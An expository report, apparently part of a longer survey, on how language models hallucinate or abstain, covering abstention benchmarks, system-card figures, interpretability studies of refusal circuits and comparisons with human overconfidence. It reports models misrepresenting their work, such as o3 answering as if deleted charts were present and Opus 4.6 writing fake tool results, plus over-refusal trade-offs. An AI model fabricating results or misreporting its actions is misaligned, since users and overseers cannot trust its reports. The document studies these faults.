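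They did this although the prompt had told them not to invent an answer if a question had a false premise or an impossible scenario. A likely reason is that a question with an impossible premise still contains every number needed for the calculation, whereas a missing number stops it. Nearly every school problem in the training text has an answer, and the models supplied one here much as they supplied clever readings for riddles that had no trick. This explanation doesn't fit every row, since the models usually caught fabricated evidence, which can also leave the arithmetic intact.

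The near-zero scores may overstate the fault. School problems often feature dragons and talking animals, and pupils are expected to add up a dragon's heads anyway. Whether "7" is a mistake depends on whether the reader takes the story as a description of something real or as a way to pose a sum. The prompt did specify the first reading, but only a language model checked that the questions were unanswerable, and Golsefid acknowledges that nobody compared the grader's scores with human judgements.

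The two studies seem to disagree about missing information. The models Golsefid tested nearly always noticed it, while those Kirichenko and colleagues tested often didn't. The prompts probably explain much of this difference. Golsefid warned the models that information might be missing, while Kirichenko and colleagues gave no warning in the main AbstentionBench tests. If so, a warning works well when a quantity is missing but hardly at all when the premise is impossible.

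### Pictures that nobody supplied

Developers test for a related fault and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's behaviour and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which all the charts were deleted from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. The reasoning model o3 responded deceptively 87% of the time, in most cases presumably by answering as if it had received the chart. GPT-5's thinking model responded deceptively 9% of the time.

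OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The word suggests an intention to mislead, which this test can't establish. The same card gives three more comparisons. The last row of the table gives OpenAI's recall figures as failure rates, so that lower is better in every row.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about deleted charts | 87% | 9% |
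| Questions that require a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench, failures to abstain | 56% | 47% |

The improvement is huge on missing charts and modest on AbstentionBench. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks it couldn't complete, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The missing-chart test closely resembles that training, while AbstentionBench also covers opinions, unknown facts and false premises. This suggests that a model can learn to report a missing file without learning much about unanswerable questions in general. Reasoning models also don't have to get worse at abstaining, since GPT-5's thinking model did better than o3 on all four tests.

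The gain didn't fully carry over to the next models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. Part of the cause was that GPT-5.2 gave priority to the format required by some prompts, such as "Only output an integer", which leaves no permitted way to say that the chart is missing. This is a fault in the test as well as in the model, but software often sends models prompts like this, and a made-up integer would then pass unnoticed into the next step.

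Anthropic runs a similar test with 500 prompts that refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in April 2026 the model handled 93.8% of them without inventing anything, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. Another 500 prompts asked for work with tools the model didn't have, such as running a program or querying a database. Mythos Preview avoided inventing results on 84.8% of these, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 often wrote out fake tool results as if the program had run.

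False premises remained harder. Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of them, only four points more than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's prompts differ from OpenAI's, so Anthropic's 93.8% can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 91% on deleted charts. In both companies' tests, though, models have improved most at noticing that a file or tool is missing.

A model can also become more cautious about its inputs while becoming less cautious about facts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs. On factual questions without web access, however, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. If a single willingness to answer controlled both behaviors, they would have changed in the same direction.

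### Refusing too much

A program that always abstains would get a perfect score on Golsefid's unanswerable problems and on every missing-chart question, so a test also needs questions that do have an answer. AbstentionBench includes them, and measures excessive abstention through precision:

precision = correct abstentions / all abstentions

Suppose a test has 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and a model abstains on 60 of the unanswerable ones and 5 of the answerable ones. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 60/65, or 92%. A program that always abstains has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 50%. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high, so they focused on recall.

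The precision of a model's abstentions depends on the mix of questions, so high precision on a benchmark may not carry over to ordinary use, where perhaps only 5% of questions are unanswerable. Given 100 unanswerable and 1,900 answerable questions, the same model would abstain correctly on 60 and wrongly on 95. Its precision would fall to 39% although its behaviour hadn't changed. The share of answerable questions on which a model abstains, 5% in both cases, would be more useful to users.

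The other studies give less evidence of how often models reject questions they could answer. Golsefid used the warning about false premises only with unanswerable problems, so nobody knows how many answerable ones it would have led the models to reject. It's therefore unclear whether phi4-mini, which beat much stronger models on impossible premises, spotted more of them or simply refuses more readily. OpenAI reported recall on AbstentionBench but not precision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports very low rates of "over-refusal", but the term refers to turning down harmless requests on sensitive subjects for safety reasons, so these rates don't show whether the model doubts questions it could answer.

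A model can also ask for more information than it needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a model that sought much less context on health questions than GPT-5.2. It did better when the user had already supplied enough information and worse when something might be missing. Its overall score hardly moved, from 63.3% to 62.6%, so neither change is visible from that score alone. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks the user when the answer could change the outcome. That rule is sensible for a question about a dog's prednisone, where the dog's weight changes the dose, but the model has to judge which gaps matter.

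### Moses, Nixon and the captain's age

People also answer questions that contain errors. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most said two, although they knew the man in the story was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Later experiments found that people often miss such errors even when warned to look for them, much as a warning failed with language models in Golsefid's experiment.

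The illusion depends on the wrong name being close to the right one. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with a story about water, and few people are fooled if the question names Nixon instead. Answering "two" is also partly cooperative, since the listener can tell what the speaker meant to ask. The most useful reply is "Two, though it was Noah", which would pass under AbstentionBench's grading instructions, while a bare "two" would fail.

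The closest human case for arithmetic is an old puzzle: "A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" When French researchers gave it to primary-school children around 1980, most combined the numbers and gave an age. The children had learned, much as a model might, that a problem in a mathematics lesson has an answer and that they should use the numbers in it. Nobody had warned them that the puzzle might be faulty, so their results aren't comparable with the scores above 0.9 that Golsefid's models achieved on missing information.

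Neither Golsefid nor Kirichenko and colleagues gave their questions to people, so the studies can't show whether adults would do better. A premise that is almost true, as in the Moses question, fools people, but an absurd one, as in the Nixon question, usually doesn't. A box of 10 kiwis that yields 14 is closer to the absurd kind. If adults given the same warning caught most such cases, the older models' near-total failure on them would be a real difference from people. The false-premise scores for newer models don't separate near misses from absurdities, so they can't show whether any such difference remains.

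## What happens inside a model when it does not know

An invented answer looks the same whether or not the model had an internal signal that it lacked the real one, but the two cases need different fixes. If there is no signal, the model needs a better way to detect gaps in its knowledge. If there is a signal and the model answers anyway, developers mainly need to connect the signal to the model's behaviour. Researchers look for the signal by reading and editing activations, as others did with the taxi's position in Manhattan.

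### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. They scored every feature by

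share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Some features separated the two groups well for all four kinds of name. One responded to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly every question about unknown names and could refuse one about a famous basketball player. Without any intervention, it declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

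These edits were very large, about twice the size of the activations, so they show that the feature can control refusal but not that it normally does. The researchers got better evidence by altering the weights so that the model could no longer represent the unknown-name feature. It then refused far less often. They had found the features in the pretrained model, before it learned to refuse, so post-training probably taught the chat model to use a signal that already existed.

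### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features affect each other in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When the model was given only the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with nothing to indicate a chat, it continued with "pickleball". When it was asked in a chat, as an assistant, which sport he plays, it apologised and answered that it had no definite record of him.

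The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when the model acts as an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A name like Michael Jordan instead activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

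This arrangement can fail when the model recognises the name but doesn't know the fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. Those features suppressed the default refusal, and the model then gave a plausible paper from his field. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. Without this intervention, it declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher whose name didn't activate those features.

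This account is convincing for a few examples, but incomplete. The edits had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Recognising the subject is not knowing the fact

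*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the two separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before a model began its answer, a simple classifier could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random pair, one of each kind, in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5.

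This signal was nearly perfect even in the smallest model, but the accuracy of the answers depended heavily on model size. From smallest to largest, the models gave reliable answers for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes by a strict standard, and for 6, 16, 24 and 33 by a lenient one. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once. The signal alone therefore does not make a model abstain, which fits the idea that post-training has to connect it to refusal.

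Telling right answers from wrong ones about famous athletes was much harder, and no measure did it consistently across the four models. Ferrando and colleagues had similar difficulty. Their best feature for predicting errors in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu. The model is then recalling something it learned about Obama, much as it does when it answers correctly. When a model invents a birthplace for a person it doesn't know, the answer has no such link to the name.

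The researchers separated these two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed a wrong answer's probabilities more than it changed those of the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the name. In Llama 3 8B, methods for detecting hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Fine-tuning the model to refuse such questions led it to refuse 82% of those with unassociated errors and 33% of those with associated ones.

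Some of the resemblance is guaranteed by the sorting method, which selects errors that, like correct answers, depend on the subject's name. But the researchers found the same resemblance in other parts of the calculation, and the fine-tuning result matters in practice however they sorted the errors. Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of all answers about the most popular third of subjects and 1% of those about the least popular third. A signal based on familiarity is therefore weakest for the subjects people probably ask about most.

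The type of question may also matter. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that models represent some relations by a general scheme that easily produces a plausible answer for any subject. This could hide that the model has learned nothing about the particular subject in question.

### Locating the commit-abstain circuit

The studies of names do not show which parts of a model determine whether it answers or abstains. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for these parts in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no known answer and questions about passages that lacked the necessary information.

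They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token, using the scores that it converts into token probabilities. The researchers listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The margin is

margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

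A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply 97.6% of the time.

The measure of wrongful answers, called false commitment, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the margin is zero or above. It excludes wrong answers to answerable questions. It averaged 27% and ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgement, because Qwen 3.5 9B also preferred to abstain on 45% of the answerable questions. The margin still helped separate answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81.

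Reasonable replies can also count as false commitments. According to one passage, many of the Labour Party's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament. The question was whose key figures had returned, and Ministral 3B replied that Labour's had not. The reply corrects the question's mistake, but it counts as a false commitment because the dataset labels the question unanswerable. AbstentionBench would probably have counted it as an abstention.

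To find the responsible parts, Nguyen and colleagues selected the 72 to 87 components of each model whose effect on the margin differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions. Some were attention heads, and the others were MLP blocks, which process the information at each token's position. They gave each component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They then used software to adjust the gates so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

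From this starting point, they ran the adjustment twice more, once with added pressure to open all the gates and once with added pressure to close them. The gate of an irrelevant component opens or closes with the pressure. The researchers called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. These two types of component form the circuit, which typically contains about 5% of a model's heads and MLP blocks.

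A component's label depends on how its effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not on whether it pushes toward answering or abstaining. A component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones gets the abstention label, although it pushes toward answering both times. This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components unexpectedly led the models to answer more often. After the removal, 31.7% of all decisions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. Some of the removed components had probably been helping the models abstain.

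Models' preference for answering unanswerable questions grew through about the first 80% of the layers, whether they eventually answered or declined. It then fell sharply on the questions they declined, but kept growing until about 90% of the way through the layers on those they answered. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models do correct toward abstaining, but that the correction comes late and is often too weak.

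### Strengthening the abstention components

If the correction is too weak, multiplying the output of the components that promote abstention should reduce false commitment. The table shows the rate of false commitment on held-out questions as the researchers increased the multiplier. They tracked only the unanswerable questions that a model had answered at normal strength, so the rate could not rise above its starting value.

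| Model | Normal | ×3 | ×10 | ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19.5% | 10.8% | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 22.8% | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 22.4% |
| Ministral 3B | 25.2% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 38.0% | 24.5% | 36.8% | 38.0% |
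| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 22.5% | 11.9% |

Tripling the components' output cut the rate by more than half in Qwen 3.5 4B but barely changed it in Gemma 3 4B, mainly because the models' scores differed in how strongly they favored answering to begin with. On the questions each model had wrongly answered, Gemma's average margin fell from 11.8 to 7.9, which still clearly favored answering, while Qwen's fell from 2.1 to −0.4, which no longer did. Scores from different models aren't on exactly the same scale, but Gemma's margin evidently started much further from zero.

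Even where the intervention worked, it made the models more reluctant to answer in general but no better at identifying which questions had answers. At ×3, false commitment fell from 29.6% to 19.7% on average, but the share of answerable questions on which the models abstained rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, overall accuracy would rise only from 69.2% to 69.4%.

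Nguyen and colleagues did improve judgement by using the circuit differently. They trained a small classifier to decide whether the model should answer, based on each component's contribution to the margin. This raised accuracy from 69.2% to 81.4%, while a classifier that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit reached only about 69%. The circuit therefore holds information that the model does not use when deciding whether to answer. Most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions. Wrongful abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, which implies that false commitment fell only from about 30% to about 25%.

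The classifier was most accurate, at 92%, on one dataset of questions with no known answer. Its accuracy was 75% and 77% on the two datasets where a passage lacked the information needed. Questions about unsolved problems may be easy to recognise by their subject or wording. On a new dataset of such questions, the classifier averaged 76%, compared with 67% for the models' own margins, so part of what it had learned carried over.

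### Why very strong interventions stopped working

In most of the models, multiplying the components' output by 100 brought false commitment back to its starting level or close to it. This happens partly because of how a transformer combines its components. Each one adds its output to a running total, and before the next layer reads that total, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size. Let h be the output of the strengthened component, α the multiplier and R everything else in the total. When α is very large,

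(R + αh) / size(R + αh) ≈ h / size(h)

The multiplier cancels out and R almost disappears. If R has size 10 and h has size 1, h is still a minor part of the total at ×3 but makes up about 99% of it at ×1,000. Increasing the multiplier further then has little effect, and the next layer receives almost none of the other information about the question.

This explains why the results level off, but not why they level off near the original rate. By contrast, strengthening the commitment-promoting components to ×100 nearly eliminated wrongful abstention in every model except the two Gemmas. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention components can correct a decision but can't produce abstention by themselves.

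A simpler possibility is that the strongest interventions reduced the model to nonsense, which would nearly always count as answering because only 17 tokens count as abstaining. That would raise false commitment and lower wrongful abstention whichever components the researchers had strengthened. The moderate interventions are therefore better evidence about what the components do. The Gemmas may have kept improving at ×100 because R is larger relative to h in those models, so it takes a larger multiplier to overwhelm everything else.

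### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

A model can also partly know a fact, so that it recognises the answer but cannot give it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this the generation-verification gap and study how it arises in training. They made up 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was right. Half the score for the second task came from rejecting wrong proposals, so always saying yes would earn only 50%.

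All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. At some points, they verified facts well above chance but could state almost none. This is probably because verifying a fact requires choosing between yes and no, while stating it requires picking the right name over every other name. People similarly find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it. More training usually closed the gap, although Phi-4 mini, one of the smaller models, kept it throughout. Training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to state the original facts faster than the ability to verify them.

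The researchers then replaced the answer to each fact and continued training on the new version. The models switched to stating the new answer, but when asked to verify, they often accepted both it and the old one. The new sentences never included a correction of the old answer, and real news often leaves this out too. Accepting both may be reasonable for some facts, since a disease can have two cures, but it is clearly a mistake when only one answer can be right, as with the holder of an office.

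Pop charts provide a better test, because only one song can hold a given position in a given week. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a particular position on the Billboard Hot 100 in a particular week. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song when it had held that position in the week before or after than when it was a random song from the top ten. This resembles the result with the invented facts, though the models may simply have confused neighbouring weeks.

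The gap also appears in these larger models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 with little reasoning gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice proposes the right score and Bob a wrong one. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it will accept only Alice's 70% of the time, only Bob's 2%, both 10% and neither 18%.

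A model could therefore catch some of the answers it invents by checking them before replying. But the check will miss outdated answers that the model still accepts. Letting models reason more did not close the gap. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, declined most requests to state poorly covered facts but was less cautious when asked to verify them.

### From small open models to the largest

The evidence partly answers whether models lack an internal signal that they don't know something or have the signal and fail to use it. When a name is unfamiliar, the signal is strong, and the problem is getting the model to act on it. When the name is familiar but the model recalls the wrong fact about it, the signal is often too weak to separate errors from correct answers. Training a model to refuse more often will help less with those errors, and may make it withhold correct answers that look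 the same internally.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the leading models. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their method on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and the classifier still improved accuracy by about 6 percentage points on new datasets. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones, though, and results vary widely even between models of similar size. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial model, but it dates from 2024, and the evidence about it comes from selected examples. Davidson and colleagues tested more recent commercial models, but only through their answers, which give no direct evidence about internal signals.

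Post-training may connect the internal signal to refusal more effectively in larger models, as the difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Polish models suggests. But larger models also recognise more names, so more of their remaining errors may concern familiar subjects, where the signal is least reliable.

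## How confidence compares with accuracy, in models and in people

Users can't see a model's activations, so they have to judge an answer by how sure the model sounds, or by the fact that it answered at all. Researchers measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities it gives to its answers, asking it to state its confidence as a percentage, or observing which questions it declines. A model may be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly overconfident on another.

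### Probabilities, percentages and a very hard exam

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models can predict what they know. On multiple-choice questions in a clear format, the probabilities that large models gave to the options matched how often those options were right. The researchers also trained a model to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly before proposing an answer. They had it answer each trivia question many times and used the share of right answers as the training target.

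The model's estimates of whether it knew an answer changed sensibly when it was given new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it estimated an 18% chance that it knew. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on Idaho's hall of fame. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the estimates still helped to separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but the percentages were less accurate.

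OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that post-training can damage calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 points after. Both figures come from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, so they don't measure how confident GPT-4 would have sounded in conversation.

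Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, asks models to state their confidence as a percentage. Most early models had calibration errors above 70%. GPT-4o got about 3% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89%. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. The gaps of 30, 0 and 20 points in this report's first calibration table average about 17, but this method gives 21.

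Part of these errors arose because the organisers kept questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. On a test made only of the 100 questions it failed, it would state 90% confidence and get none right. The selection of questions can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 wasn't used for filtering and still had an error of 73%, although it may share weaknesses with the models that were.

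By late 2025 the exam's leaderboard listed GPT-5 with about 25% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. The error had fallen by more than accuracy had risen since GPT-4o, so GPT-5 was probably also stating lower confidence. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a revised version with 1,000 questions. Models are still asked for a confidence score, but Artificial Analysis ranks them on accuracy alone, so a wrong answer given with 95% confidence hurts a model's ranking no more than one given with 20% confidence.

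### What AA-Omniscience measures

The company's own AA-Omniscience benchmark does penalise wrong answers. It infers a model's confidence from whether the model answers at all, not from a stated percentage. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models had no web access. They were told in the prompt that admitting they didn't know was better than giving a wrong answer, but they weren't told the penalty.

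One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The main measure is

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

For the AA hallucination rate, partly correct replies count among the questions not answered correctly, but not as wrong answers.

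The grading can be strict. If a feature first appeared in version 1.5.0 of a program, the grading model is instructed to mark "1.5" as wrong. Some answers counted as hallucinations are therefore incomplete answers that many users would accept.

Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads it, with 79% correct and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its AA hallucination rate is those wrong answers as a share of the 21% of questions it didn't answer fully correctly, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

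Two models tied for the lowest rate, 4%: Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting, and its sister model Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting, where it got 48% right. At its own high setting, Carbon got 58% right with a rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The missing figures in the table were filled in by calculation, so they are approximate.

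| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Partly correct or abstained | Net score | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 4% |

Which model ranks first depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score deducts one point for each, and Fable leads by a wide margin. If the models' answers stayed the same but the penalty were more than about three points, Carbon would overtake Fable. Above about four points, Argon would rank first, although it answers only half the questions.

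### A high rate does not prove overconfidence

The 57% doesn't show that Fable is bad at judging what it doesn't know. Fable gave a right or wrong answer to about 91 questions in every hundred, and 87% of those answers were right. If it had been exactly 87% confident in each answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated and still made the same 12 errors. It would also have been right to answer all 91 questions, because with a penalty of one point, answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

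Fable might instead have been 99% sure of every answer, which would be serious overconfidence. The benchmark doesn't record confidence, so it can't distinguish these cases. It measures how a model decides whether to answer, which depends on the model's tolerance for risk as well as its knowledge of its limits.

The denominator also means that a model can be penalized for answering more questions correctly. Suppose that, in every hundred questions, Fable correctly answered one on which it now abstains. It would give no more wrong answers, but its AA hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its main index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The extra right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for hallucination, which could lower Fable's place in the index.

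The questions left in the denominator also differ from model to model. Most of the questions Fable can't answer are ones that hardly any model can, while those Argon can't answer include many that Fable can. The rate therefore measures each model's behavior on a different set of questions.

### Refusing almost everything

A model that can answer very few questions correctly can still get a low AA hallucination rate by abstaining nearly all the time. On the first version of the benchmark, the lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion adjustable values. On version 1.1, the small LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, lower than Carbon's at its high setting. If a small model got 5 of 100 questions right and 1 wrong, and abstained on the other 94, its rate would be about 1% and its net score 4.

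The net score is less vulnerable to this strategy, but when the benchmark appeared, a program that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked behind only three of the 36 models tested. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

A model with a low rate can still have a poor net score. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, which was among the lowest rates at the time. That came to about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, more than its right ones, so its net score was below zero. GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% right but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all the questions. Someone without another source would learn more true facts from GPT-5 than from Claude 4.5 Haiku, but also many more false ones.

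Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models tended to answer more questions correctly but weren't consistently better at declining to answer when they didn't know. This agrees with the results for Llama on unanswerable questions, and with the evidence that models' internal signals of ignorance are weakest for familiar subjects.

### What improved during 2026

Scores on the first version rose quickly. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Early in 2026, VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had taken the lead with 13. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 43.

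| First version of the benchmark | Right | Wrong | Net score | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, early 2026 | 54% | 40% | 13 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |

Some of these figures are again calculated from the others. Most of the gain in net score between the two Claude models came from knowing more. Fable 5.1 gave 31 more right answers per hundred questions than Claude 4.1 Opus, and only about 7 fewer wrong ones. When it lacked the right answer, it was more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong one. This may not mean it was worse at judging its limits, since the questions it still couldn't answer were harder, but its higher net score isn't evidence that it was better.

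Scores on version 1.1 aren't comparable with this series because Artificial Analysis changed the questions. It removed those that models had largely mastered and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise from 44 on the old version to 67 on the new one probably understates the progress, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure it. Within version 1.1, the Gemini 4 models provide the best evidence of improved restraint. Argon got nearly half the questions right while making about two errors per hundred, a combination no leading model came close to when the benchmark launched.

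The results from both versions have the same limits. The questions are in English and draw heavily on American and British sources. They are deliberately difficult, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use. GPT-5 wrote and revised the original questions, which could favour models that resemble it.

### Long conversations, with and without a search engine

A short factual question gives a model a clear chance to abstain, but in a long answer it has to choose whether to abstain on every claim. In February 2026 Dongyang Fan and colleagues published HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by further questions in the same conversation. The models had to cite a source for their factual claims. An automated judge then searched the web for the cited documents, read them and checked whether they supported what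 the model had written.

The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time. Without search, the same model hallucinated about 60% of the time. Search reduced invented references much more than it reduced unsupported claims. A model with search usually cites a document that exists, but it may still attribute to that document a claim it doesn't contain, which is harder for users to notice because the link works.

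Errors also carried over between turns. A model that had invented a reference in its first reply sometimes repeated it later, because its earlier text was now part of its input. The models were better at declining questions about things the researchers had made up than about real but obscure things. An obscure court case, for example, may appear in the training data just enough for a model to produce something plausible about it.

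The 30% comes from claims in long answers, while an AA hallucination rate comes from questions that a model failed to answer, so the two can't be compared. The 30% also includes claims that may be true but lack support in the cited source. The models in the original study are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. The difference between invented references and unsupported claims will probably remain as scores change, because finding a document and reporting it accurately are separate tasks.

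### People are overconfident too

Psychologists have found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy in people. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and had them estimate how likely each answer was to be right. When people said they were certain, they were right only about 80% of the time. Some were willing to bet on their answers at odds that would have lost them a lot of money.

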